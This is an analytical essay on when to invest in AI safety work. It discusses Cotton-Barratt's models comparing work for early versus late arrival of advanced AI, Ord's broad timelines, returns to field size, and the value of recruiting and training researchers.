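Cotton-Barratt expected the law to break down at the very beginning and end of a field, and AI safety was at its beginning. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress. If it measures progress well, extra work in a new field of 20,000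 people is a tenth as valuable as in one of 200, rather than a hundredth as the logarithmic law implies.

According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy came to treat returns on its grants as logarithmic by default, citing Cotton-Barratt's model, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell. On that curve, extra money is only about 5.6 times less useful in a field a hundred times larger. This is weak evidence about returns to research, because GiveWell mostly funds established health programmes, but it shows that the estimated value of extra money depends heavily on the choice of curve.

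The argument for an early start depends heavily on which kind of returns we assume. In the example with a 10% chance of an early deadline, work done now is twelve times as valuable as postponed work with logarithmic returns, but only about twice as valuable with square-root returns. Ord also found it plausible to discount for nearsightedness, making work done now worth just a tenth as much if AI turns out to be far away. With that discount, work done now is still eleven times as valuable with logarithmic returns, but only about 20% more valuable with square-root returns.

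### Neglected for a reason

A field may also be small because well-informed people have looked at the problem and decided that they can't do much about it. Suppose two problems are equally important and each has a 50% chance of being solvable, but one has a total of 200 researcher-years and the other has 20,000. With logarithmic returns, an extra year on the smaller one is a hundred times as valuable. If the experts' lack of interest is a reason to lower our estimate of the smaller problem's chance to 5%, an extra year on it is ten times as valuable. The estimate would have to fall to 0.5% before the two were equal.

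Cotton-Barratt allowed for this by multiplying the value of work by the probability that the problem has a solution, which is tiny for a perpetual motion machine. He included a separate factor for problems that can probably be solved but not any time soon, such as sending people to other stars. The timing objection concerns this second factor. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars implies that AI safety in 2015 was this kind of problem, and if he was right, the field's small size was no reason to join it.

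The reason for the neglect matters as much as the neglect. The argument in 80,000 Hours' notes is about people who ignore a problem because they care less about it. Their neglect reflects their values and is no evidence that the work is hopeless. Critics such as Ng thought nobody could do productive work on the problem yet, though they did not claim to be indifferent to human extinction. That judgement should worry someone about to start. The argument is also restricted to opportunities that society almost takes up. According to the notes, those that society does not seriously consider could be "arbitrarily bad", and AI safety in early 2014 was surely nearer to that group.

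Karnofsky attributed the neglect of AI safety largely to weak professional incentives, and most of the researchers his staff interviewed did not seem to have spent much time thinking about the risks. If hardly anyone has examined a problem, the lack of people working on it is only weak evidence that it is intractable. But Ord was one of the few people who had examined this one, and he still advised leaving most of the direct research until later.

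### Work that others would have done

All these calculations assume that an extra year of work raises the total by one year. Cotton-Barratt called this "unresponsive funding" and knew the assumption could be wrong in either direction. New work can show other people that a field is worth joining, but it can also use up the best opportunities, leaving other funders less reason to give. If each extra year leads others to do half a year less, its value halves, and if it leads them to add two years, its value triples. Displaced people and money can still be useful elsewhere, though a donor may think them less useful there.

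Karnofsky thought the big AI laboratories might end up covering everything themselves, which could reduce the value of his grants even if the grants didn't change what the laboratories did. If the laboratories' own efforts were going to bring the total to 20,000 researcher-years before the deadline, a year of work he funded in 2016 would be worth a hundredth of what the field's size that year suggested. He concluded that the case for neglectedness was fairly strong but left plenty of room for doubt.

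Cotton-Barratt guessed that other funders would hardly react in the very short term, might follow a newcomer into the field in the medium term, and might cut back in the long term. He still assumed that their funding would not respond, because he thought this was approximately correct, but he wanted data on how the assumption failed. The assumption is least safe for the earliest work, because everyone else has more time to respond. If someone starts in 2015 on a problem with a deadline in 2050, others have 35 years.

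## How the Future of Humanity Institute weighed early against late arrival

In a 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt argued that the AI safety field might be doing too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, even if early arrival was unlikely. His reason was that many people can work on a danger that is decades away, but only those already in the field, or close to joining it, can do much about one that comes soon. Someone who started working on AI safety in 2015 could expect many others to join by 2050. If advanced AI had been due in 2025, most of the people who might have helped would still have been at school or in other jobs.

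He agreed with Ord that most considerations favoured meta-level work at first and object-level work later, but he added two that favour more object-level work straight away. Plans that take decades to produce results may never do so, because another catastrophe comes first or unforeseen events ruin them. People working now can also supply a much larger share of all the work on an early danger than on a late one, so with diminishing returns, each year of their work counts for more against the early danger.

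A reader of Ord's 2014 essay had already suggested that people who start sooner do a larger fraction of the total work. Someone replied that early starters just take the easiest problems and leave fewer of them for everyone else. That is a good reply if other people do join later, but Cotton-Barratt's argument is about the case where AI arrives before they can.

He divided the future into AI-soon, where people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and AI-later, where it takes 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because work done in 2015 would probably matter less if AI took that long. The 20-year boundary was somewhat arbitrary, but he thought the best strategies might diverge at about that point. Encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety could take decades to help, so it suits AI-later. AI-soon calls for direct research, for instance on how to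 give an AI human values. With less time, researchers may also have to guess what kind of AI will arrive and solve the problem only for that kind.

### The direct value of extra work

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model assumes that extra work has no effect on how much anyone else does. The value of a unit of work is then the probability that its scenario happens, multiplied by the chance that this unit makes the difference between solving the safety problem and failing to. With S for AI-soon and L for AI-later, the comparison is:

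v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- v is the value of one extra unit of work on the scenario.
- p is the probability that the scenario happens.
- n is the relevance of work done now, compared with work done just before AI arrives. This is where nearsightedness comes in.
- r is the total work, weighted by relevance, that people will have done by the time they need a solution, if the scenario happens.

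A result above 1 favours AI-soon work. The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work is less valuable when other people do more. Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, as he had for other problems of unknown difficulty, so the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/r.

Suppose a year of AI-soon work done in 2015 is worth 0.3 of a year done just before AI arrives, and a year of AI-later work is worth 0.2, giving a relevance ratio of 1.5. If AI-later is four times as likely as AI-soon but would receive ten times as much work in total, then a year of AI-soon work in 2015 is worth 3.75 times as much as a year of AI-later work (0.25 × 1.5 × 10). The smaller total amount of work on AI-soon more than makes up for its lower probability.

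A single estimate of r can be misleading. Suppose AI-later safety is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. Using the average, 50,500, gives an extra researcher-year a value of 1/50,500, leaving out a constant. But the average of 1/1,000 and 1/100,000 is about 1/1,980, which is about 25 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the field stays small. Cotton-Barratt therefore said that people should compare averages of 1/r. Someone in 2015 who was unsure whether AI safety would ever attract many researchers had a reason to value AI-later work more highly than a central forecast of the field's size would suggest.

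His full version also covers cases where people are more uncertain about the difficulty of one problem than the other. This rarely matters much. If one problem's difficulty might span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the answer changes by a factor of two at most.

### When work leads to more work

Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption that early work has no effect on later work was wrong, so he also tried the opposite extreme. In his growth model, the total amount of work ever done on each problem grows exponentially until the deadline. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. The comparison becomes:

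v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Here h is all the work people have done on the problem so far. The date when people need a solution has dropped out. If the total is h today and grows at a rate g for T years, it ends up as h × e^(gT). With logarithmic returns, the chance of success depends on the logarithm of this total:

ln(h × e^(gT)) = ln(h) + gT

One more unit of work today raises ln(h) by about 1/h and leaves gT unchanged, so it adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is ten or sixty years away. Over a longer wait, the extra unit grows into more units, but each adds less to the chance of success because the total is larger, and the two effects cancel exactly.

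AI-soon therefore loses the advantage it had in the direct-value model from receiving much less work by its deadline. The only remaining factor is any difference in how much work people had done by 2015. Cotton-Barratt thought that endless exponential growth was probably unrealistic and that assuming it tilted the result towards AI-later. Real fields stop growing at some point, and a field with fifty more years to go is more likely to reach that point before its deadline.

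### What his colleagues guessed

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the institute. They discussed the probability ratio before answering, but not the other three.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI-soon against AI-later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
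| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median values, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI-soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on AI-later is about one and a half times as valuable.

The individual estimates vary enough to favour either kind of work. With the lowest estimate of every ratio, the direct-value model gives 0.12, which makes AI-later work about eight times as valuable as AI-soon work. The highest estimates make AI-soon work 153 times as valuable. The growth model's extremes are 0.17 and 17. These are outer limits. Cotton-Barratt listed the answers by size, not by person, and nothing suggests that any one researcher gave the lowest or highest answer every time. But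 he did say that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's might turn a definite preference for AI-soon work into a definite preference for AI-later work.

The probability ratio matters most because it appears in both models. A ratio of 0.22 means that if AI arrives within 70 years, there is an 18% chance it arrives in the first 20. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model favours AI-soon work when this chance is above about 6%, while the growth model favours it only above 25%. The institute's median falls between these thresholds, so the models disagree.

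Both models favour AI-soon work if one uses the dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Its median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of advanced AI were 2022 and 2040, and a straight line between them puts the chance by 2035 at about 39%. Most of the researchers Cotton-Barratt asked thought early arrival was less likely than that, though at least one thought it more likely than late arrival. Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone agreed AI was much more likely to come later, which slightly overstated the agreement even within his own institute.

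### What he concluded from the models

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between his two models and drew four conclusions:

1. Work on AI-soon and work on AI-later are of similar value, in the sense that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.
2. AI-later work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and people should design it with that in mind.
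3. There is a weak case for putting more effort into AI-soon.
4. It could be valuable to get better estimates of the ratios, which hardly anyone had studied.

The argument for attracting more work is stronger than the two headline results suggest. Suppose a year of AI-soon work leads other people to do one more year before the deadline. On the institute's medians, those two years are worth 6.6 years of AI-later work, so a year of AI-later work is just as valuable if it leads others to do 5.6 more. That is a small number over several decades. A lecturer who persuades one student to spend a career in the field far exceeds it, and the growth model assumes much more recruitment than that. If early work has even a modest effect on later work, the answer moves most of the way from 3.3 towards 0.66.

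His recommendation to put more effort into AI-soon also depends on logarithmic returns, as he acknowledged. If returns follow a square root instead, which is possible for a very new field, a tenfold difference in total work changes the value of an extra unit only by a factor of about 3.2. The direct-value model then gives a ratio of 1.04, so the two scenarios are about equal. In the growth model, a 1% increase is then worth more when the final total is larger, so the deadline no longer cancels out and AI-later work is nearly five times as valuable.

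The growth model also assumes that work on one scenario does nothing for the other. Cotton-Barratt called this unrealistic and was not sure which way it pushed the answer. If AI-soon and AI-later work help each other equally, their values move closer together but stay in the same order. If the help mostly goes one way, the order can change. On the institute's medians, AI-soon work becomes as valuable as AI-later work in the growth model if a year of it does about a third as much for the growth of AI-later work as a year aimed directly at AI-later, and AI-later work does nothing for AI-soon. A reader of the report thought Elon Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute might have a similar effect, since grants for AI-soon research could create a research environment that would also produce more and better work on AI-later.

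Cotton-Barratt thought the models were crude and hesitated to take their results at face value. He also warned that the models compare areas, not individual projects, so someone choosing between two grants would still have to estimate how good each one was for its area.

### A mixture of work for different dates

He suggested "a portfolio of separate efforts" aimed at different scenarios, which he thought might be better than ignoring one scenario or looking for a single strategy that handled both well. The EA Forum topic page on timing cites his models to support the view that the best plan probably mixes work for different arrival dates.

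In the direct-value model, a result of 3.3 favors working on AI-soon only for the next few people who join. Each person who moves there increases r(S) and makes the next person's contribution less valuable. With the other medians unchanged, the advantage disappears once the amount of work expected on AI-soon rises from a tenth of the amount expected on AI-later to about a third.

### Work that will probably look wasted

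Cotton-Barratt did not want to rely on the models alone, so he also asked whether people would naturally put too much or too little into AI-soon. He saw a case for either. People like close, concrete problems, which might draw them to AI-soon, but they also hate to be wrong and look silly, which might put them off it.

If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will later understand the subject better and conclude that the probability was much lower than 1%, perhaps effectively zero. Anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have made an obvious mistake. Cotton-Barratt wrote that it was hard to ask someone to spend so long on something that would "very likely look like it was a waste of time afterwards". He thought this put people off AI-soon work more than the work's concreteness attracted them, which agreed with his tentative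 conclusion from the models. He also thought that too much such work could damage the field's credibility if AI did not arrive soon, but that people could guard against this.

Similarly, a homeowner whose house never burns down was not foolish to insure it. But a homeowner can look up how often houses burn down. If a critic said that the 1% chance of advanced AI arriving within 20 years was never real, a supporter of AI-soon work would have no record of past cases to point to.

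### Telling the two kinds of work apart

One reader, a self-described layperson, asked what AI-soon work looked like and whether MIRI's research counted. He thought funders could do little with advice about balancing AI-soon work against work for a later arrival if nobody could tell the two apart. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had avoided taking a position because the rest of the analysis did not depend on it. He did suggest studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working on ways to contain an AI, and assembling good data sets of human values in case an AI could easily learn them. Some work in computer security might also help. He thought all of these could be worth trying even though they might turn out to be useless.

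This gap is serious because two of the four ratios require estimates of how relevant AI-soon work is and how much of it people have already done, which are hard to make without knowing which projects count. For example, Soares and Fallenstein claimed that the work in MIRI's 2014 agenda would help whether AI came in ten years or a hundred. If they were right, it belongs in both totals, but the models can't count it twice because they assign each unit of work to one scenario.

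Another reader asked whether Cotton-Barratt was assuming a hard takeoff. If not, the reader thought there might be clear signposts on the way to superhuman AI, and that he should also consider the probability of dangerous AI given those earlier advances. In the models, people choose once between AI-soon and AI-later and learn nothing along the way. In reality, some of those who chose AI-later could change their plans when they saw a signpost. That reduces the need for separate AI-soon work only if the signpost leaves enough time to do the research.

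According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016), the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt to develop the model and estimate its most important numbers. He planned to take the probabilities of different dates from existing forecasts where possible. To measure nearsightedness, he would examine how good people's past proposals for dealing with coming challenges turned out to be. This was a sensible plan, because history offers more evidence about nearsightedness than about the other ratios.

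By June 2016 he had decided that the model should also distinguish futures where one group with advanced AI gains a decisive advantage over everyone else from futures where no group does. His colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Dalton's model suited technical research better than strategy, where it is harder to see what spending has achieved.

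### Ord's broad timelines

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He quoted the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, roughly what Cotton-Barratt called AI-soon. By 2026, many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, and those known for short ones expected it in less than five.

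Ord thought most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with a probability distribution that covers every arrival date well-informed people find credible. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would come between 3 and 100 years from when he was writing. He meant AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans have to produce results before AI reaches it.

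Ord argued that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. Ord pointed out that summarizing this forecast as "four years" would mislead almost everyone who heard it.

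Both of them thought early arrival much more likely than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had. Ord's median implies somewhat less than a 50% chance by 2035, the end of the AI-soon period, compared with the institute's 18%. The gap shows how much the answer can change in a decade, but the thresholds differ and Ord had eleven more years of evidence, so it doesn't mean the institute's researchers reasoned badly in 2015. If the growth model had used a chance of nearly 50% along with the other medians, AI-soon work would have come out ahead in both.

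Ord agreed with Cotton-Barratt that people should hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because humanity would be least prepared for it. He thought governments, academics and the rest of society did far too little of this, but he suspected that people who worked on AI professionally already did a great deal. They might even have been betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he wasn't sure because it is hard to see everything they work on.

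He worried that these specialists had become too reluctant to start slow projects. He had once thought there wasn't enough time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an influence. But Ord thinks there is only about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that would be useless if AI came first keeps about 80% of its value. If the book seemed more than 25% better than his next option before he considered AI timelines, it is still the better choice afterwards, even if the next option would have its effect immediately.

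The calculation treats a book as worthless if AI arrives before year five and fully valuable if it arrives just after. That overstates the book's value, since readers need time to act on what they have read. If the book took ten years to have its influence, the loss would be nearer to 40% on Ord's distribution. On Kokotajlo's, even a five-year project would lose more than half its expected value. Still, a loss of that size often won't change the decision, because one project can easily be several times as good as another. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

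His other examples of slow work were founding a research field or an organisation, completing a PhD and climbing the ranks of a government. He and MacAskill had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. This example shows how much patient work can achieve, but not how often it succeeds, because he chose a project that had worked.

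On the other side, Ord noted that AI safety will probably be less neglected later, which multiplies the value of direct work done now. He thought this gain was sometimes larger than the loss from a project finishing too late. This is Cotton-Barratt's argument from diminishing returns. In 2014, Ord had advised people to leave most of the direct research for later decades. By 2026, he put half of his probability on advanced AI arriving within twelve years, which left few later decades for that research.

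Longer waits also change which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the kind of AI may be different, the United States may have had two new presidents, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advised people to be less keen on plans that fit present conditions and more open to plans that would fail today but might work in ten years. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* makes a similar case for work that would help if AI comes in 20 or 50 years, alongside work for the next ten.

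### Replies to Ord

One commenter accepted most of this but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under two and a half years, and 50% for under five. Like Cotton-Barratt, he argued that early scenarios are more neglected and that people can see more clearly what would help in them. He added that AI is more dangerous if it comes early, which usually means people can do more to reduce the risk. He also expected work on early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, but work on late arrival to be less useful if AI came early. This asymmetry could reverse the growth model's result.

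Another commenter denied that the specialists were hedging well. If AI comes soon, he argued, people are unlikely to solve alignment in time, so a good hedge would put much more effort into delaying AI. He had also seen almost no research on how to solve the other problems of advanced AI on a short schedule. Ord's judgement about the specialists relies on counting all work aimed at early dates as a hedge, even work that has little chance of succeeding in time.

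A third objection was that Ord's threshold was too vague, because people could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over the world. Ord agreed but knew of no precise substitute that would serve the same purpose. If he had asked when AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs, he would also have had to forecast how that date related to the deadline for alignment, and the answer might depend on a few jobs that people reserve for humans for legal reasons. The deadline in Cotton-Barratt's models is also vague, because the models count all the work done before people need a solution, and nobody can say exactly when that is.

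In January 2026, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questioned the idea that work aimed at an early arrival of AI does more good if AI comes early than work aimed at a later arrival does if AI comes later. In it, two researchers compared worlds where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They asked how much difference people could make in each world, leaving aside how likely it was. They thanked Cotton-Barratt for comments on the draft.

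The Future of Humanity Institute accepted that scenarios in which advanced AI arrived early were more neglected, but thought people would be better equipped in later ones. The effective altruism community, which supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, had grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued, its resources would grow between twofold and sixfold from 2027 to 2035. People would also understand the problem better by then, although governments and others would probably be working on it too.

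The researchers also considered how valuable each scenario would be to save, which Cotton-Barratt had treated as equal. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the surviving world is likely to go badly for other reasons, such as a small group seizing power. They estimated that a world that avoided takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if the automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027. A very sudden change in 2027 would make it easier to seize power, while a delay until 2045 would give authoritarian governments more influence, so they rated both years below 2035. By this estimate, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

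They thought that experienced researchers who could start at once might well achieve this and should therefore concentrate on earlier dates. Funders should probably aim at dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in two years. Work on making the future go well in other respects would do most good if AI came later still. The figures are very rough, and the researchers admitted that on a different day they might have put the value of the future highest for 2027. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also small next to the disagreements among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues. Their point that the answer differs between people is more useful, as his models gave one comparison for everyone.

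Ord discussed the fear of wasted work in an August 2026 interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had thought this fear kept people from doing work that would matter only if AI came soon. Ord thought it was now keeping specialists from slow projects, because they imagined AI suddenly making years of their work obsolete. He said that feeling like a chump afterwards does not mean the decision was wrong. The risk that AI comes first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even by half, but that hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

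He thought transformative AI was unlikely within nine months but couldn't rule it out, and he still considered governments' neglect of early arrival a bigger mistake than the specialists' neglect of late arrival. He was afraid that ministers would take "we don't know" as permission to believe whichever date suited them. He compared the situation to a town near a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because an eruption within the year would leave no time to build anything. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years.

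Ord thought governments and the safety community should make sure somebody was preparing for each plausible arrival date, but individuals could specialise. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should carry on with it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first.

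## Training researchers and growing the field

A researcher who spends 2015 persuading a good student to take up AI safety may add thirty years of work to the field, compared with one year if she spends it proving a theorem. Ord thought an early start most benefits work that increases the hours people will later spend on the problem (growth) or makes those hours more productive (self-improvement).

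His examples of self-improvement include education and better time management, and he counted only gains that need little upkeep. He thought it especially important to make an organisation or movement less likely to collapse or to cut off its own growth.

Training researchers early is worthwhile only if advanced AI is far enough away for them to make up the time they spend training. Suppose a two-year course makes a researcher 20% more productive for the rest of her career. If advanced AI is 35 years away, she gives up two years of work and gains the equivalent of 6.6 years, a fifth of the remaining 33. If it is 12 years away, she breaks even. If it is five years away, she would lose more work than she gained, so she should skip the course.

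Recruits are also among the general-purpose resources that Ord favoured. A researcher who trains in 2015 and chooses her problem in 2035 avoids most of the losses from nearsightedness, if she is willing and able to change direction.

### A hundred hours for one

Ord claimed that an early hour of movement building could yield a hundred later hours, but he gave no calculation. He said only that a young movement could grow by a double-digit percentage each year. Suppose an hour of recruiting brings in one more hour of labour, and this addition then grows at the same rate as the movement, because recruits find other recruits. The table shows how many hours of labour this would produce.

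| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 10% | 2.6 hours | 11 hours |
| 20% | 6.2 hours | 95 hours |
| 30% | 14 hours | 706 hours |

So the claim requires growth of about 20% a year for 25 years, the shorter of the two waits Ord took from the expert survey. At 10% a year, the return is still good but about a ninth of what he suggested.

An hour spent recruiting can return a hundred hours of work even if the new recruit never recruits anyone else. If someone spends 100 hours persuading and advising a student who then works in the field for six years, the student contributes about 10,000 hours. But those hours count as a return only if she would not have joined anyway. If there was a 90% chance that she would have read *Superintelligence* and applied by herself, the expected return falls to ten hours of work for each hour spent.

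A movement can't keep growing by 20% a year forever. Ord expected growth to level off once the people who were easiest to reach or most interested had joined. If growth stops after ten years, an hour of early work has become about six hours, not 95. He suggested treating growth that will soon plateau as self-improvement. A charity that learns to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 has made a large and lasting gain, but one that doesn't keep compounding.

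Even the six-hour estimate may be too high. If a fixed number of people will ever be interested, recruiting one of them early only means that she joins sooner. Tomasik's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* gives an example in which a quantity grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46 and finally 50, where it stays until the end of the 23rd period. The sum over all periods is 884. Starting one period further along raises the sum to 933, a gain of 5.5%, even though the quantity initially grew by close to 100% per period.

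A head start adds proportionally much more if a deadline comes before the field stops growing. In Tomasik's example, it raises the total over the first five periods from 28 to 51 (82%), and over the first ten from 234 to 283 (21%). Tomasik applied this point to advanced AI, though he was thinking of the values people might permanently build into it. He thought an extra year could matter a lot if AI arrived while the movement was still growing steeply. Early recruiting is therefore most valuable when the wait is long enough for recruits to become useful but too short for the field to reach its full size. Cotton-Barratt's growth model doesn't include a limit on the field's size.

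### The haste consideration

Matt Wage had gone further than Ord in 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration* (2012), which was about doing good in general and not about AI. He guessed that most people who went about it strategically could, in under two years, convince one other person to become at least as effective an altruist as they were. He then compared two lives:

- You do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world.
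- You spend two years convincing one such person, who would otherwise have done nothing, and then you stop.

Recruiting someone as effective as you now does at least as much good as starting the work yourself later, because she will do at least as much as you would have done. Wage therefore concluded that the next two years could matter more than all the years after them. Many people objected that someone who started late might go on to convince ten others. Wage replied that the recruit would achieve something at least as good, since she is by definition as effective as you.

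The logic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on how long it takes to recruit an equal. If every member of a movement, including each new recruit, could produce an equal in two years, the movement would grow by 41% a year, and one person would become about 5,800 after 25 years. Tomasik tested this kind of reasoning on the past. If an activist movement had been growing by 50% a year in the 1970s, a year of one person's work in 1975 would have been worth about 190,000 person-years in 2005. He thought only someone like Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement in the West, could have come near that figure, and he presumed that the movement would have emerged in some form without Singer.

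In a comment on Wage's post, which Tomasik quotes, Ord found it fairly uncontroversial that recruiting could be the most important work at the start of a movement. Google's founders, for instance, were better off spending some of their time hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring, than writing all the code themselves. But he thought the case for hurrying depended on how quickly recruiting became harder. For example, if only four people in the world are interested, one can convince them now or later.

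Wage and Ord gave students different advice. Wage saw years of study with nothing altruistic in them as a major drawback of a career, while Ord used a university degree as his example of something to do early. For AI safety, Ord's advice looks better, because Wage's argument depends on recruits being as effective as their recruiter, and technical researchers need years of study to become that effective.

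Nine years after Wage's post, *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reported that nobody in the effective altruism movement seemed to believe the argument any more. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010, but by only about 10% a year in 2018 to 2020. Individual recruiters also ran out of easy prospects. The writer achieved most by recruiting a few close friends from school and a local discussion group, and his later efforts did less good than direct work. He suggested that some students should spend about a month recruiting full-time, and others perhaps a year. This is one person's experience, but it explains why an accurate estimate of the value of someone's first recruit may be badly wrong for the tenth.

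### From student to supervisor

A research field takes time to grow because somebody has to train the new researchers. Training times vary a good deal, but suppose a student becomes interested two years before finishing a first degree, spends five years on a doctorate, and needs three more to become an independent researcher who can supervise others. It would then take ten years for that student to go from first becoming interested to taking on a first student.

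Suppose also that the field starts with ten supervisors, that each of them trains five new supervisors every ten years, and that nobody leaves.

| Years until advanced AI | New generations of supervisors | Supervisors if training starts now | Supervisors if training starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 360 | 60 |
| 30 | 3 | 2,160 | 360 |

A ten-year delay removes one generation of training, which here leaves the field with a sixth of the supervisors it would otherwise have had. Sixfold growth in a decade is almost exactly 20% a year, so the table shows what Ord's hundred hours would require of a research field. Each supervisor would have to train five others every decade, whereas a supervisor in a field that isn't growing needs to train only one successor in a whole career. The field would also need jobs for everyone trained.

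Students do useful research before they can supervise anyone, so the table understates what a young field can achieve. An established professor who moves from another part of AI can also supervise almost at once. But some people leave, and if 5% drop out each year, only about 60% of those who start will remain after ten years.

MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It found that many talented beginners wanted to enter the field, but technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few people well. Organisations therefore hired people who needed hardly any supervision, and they relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

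AI tools may not solve this, even if they take over beginners' work. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, but they found that experienced engineers got much more out of the tools because those engineers could tell when an AI had written badly designed code. Juniors often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later. If that continues, automation will make people with ten years of experience more valuable, and those people need to have started ten years earlier. These findings are impressions from interviews, not measurements, and MATS Research has an interest in training, but they are close to what one would expect given the ten-year pipeline.

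### Why twenty years seemed urgent to a funder

Karnofsky thought a philanthropist should treat a 20-year window as urgent. He believed that philanthropy was well suited to slow, steady support for organisations and fields, and that in many past cases it had taken a very long time to pay off. A funder who expects to need most of those 20 years to build a field has to begin at once, even if the chance of advanced AI arriving in that time is only 10%. If Karnofsky had thought that chance negligible, he would still have made AI one of his organisation's focus areas, but given it a lower priority in 2016.

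His argument relies on both the field growing slowly and the possibility that advanced AI arrives early. If advanced AI were certainly sixty years away, a funder could wait ten years and still have time for five of the ten-year generations in the example. The field would still exist when advanced AI arrived, but it would be smaller than if training had started at once, unless it had stopped growing by then.

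Slow support is also hard to evaluate. Karnofsky said it meant backing groups largely for their leadership and mission rather than their immediate plans. Someone who funds a research centre may not know for most of a decade whether its students become good supervisors.

### Which careers came first

Ord expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, from helping with movement building or course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, and finally to doing specialist technical work.

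The training pipeline complicates this order. If the field needs a large number of independent technical researchers in 2035, the ten-year pipeline means they have to become interested by 2025, and their supervisors by 2015. Some people therefore had to begin technical careers at the very start of Ord's first stage so that they could teach the specialists of his last one. His advice works better as a guide to what most people in the movement should do at each stage than as a sequence for everyone to follow. It also suits some people better than others, because a good organiser can move into fundraising after ten years, but few people can begin serious mathematics that late.

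### Research to recruit with

In his comment on Wage's post, Ord wrote that an organisation would win people over much more effectively if it spent a large part of its time, perhaps half, on the work it existed to do rather than on recruiting. People who join only to recruit others soon wonder what the recruiting is for. Half is a surprisingly large share for someone who wanted most direct research to wait, although he was writing about movements in general.

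A doctoral student needs a topic that her supervisor understands and her examiners will accept, and "reduce the risk from advanced AI" is not one. Karnofsky said that supporting a growing field could be worthwhile even if none of the research proved useful. But he expected the field to grow best if people were doing good and plausibly useful work, so a funder who mainly wants to attract researchers still has to be selective about which research to pay for.

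Early research could also win over academics who had no interest in joining a movement. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at two fields that failed to do this: cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposes tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Advocates of both wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences. They got plenty of media attention, which annoyed cryobiologists and chemists who thought their own work deserved it more.

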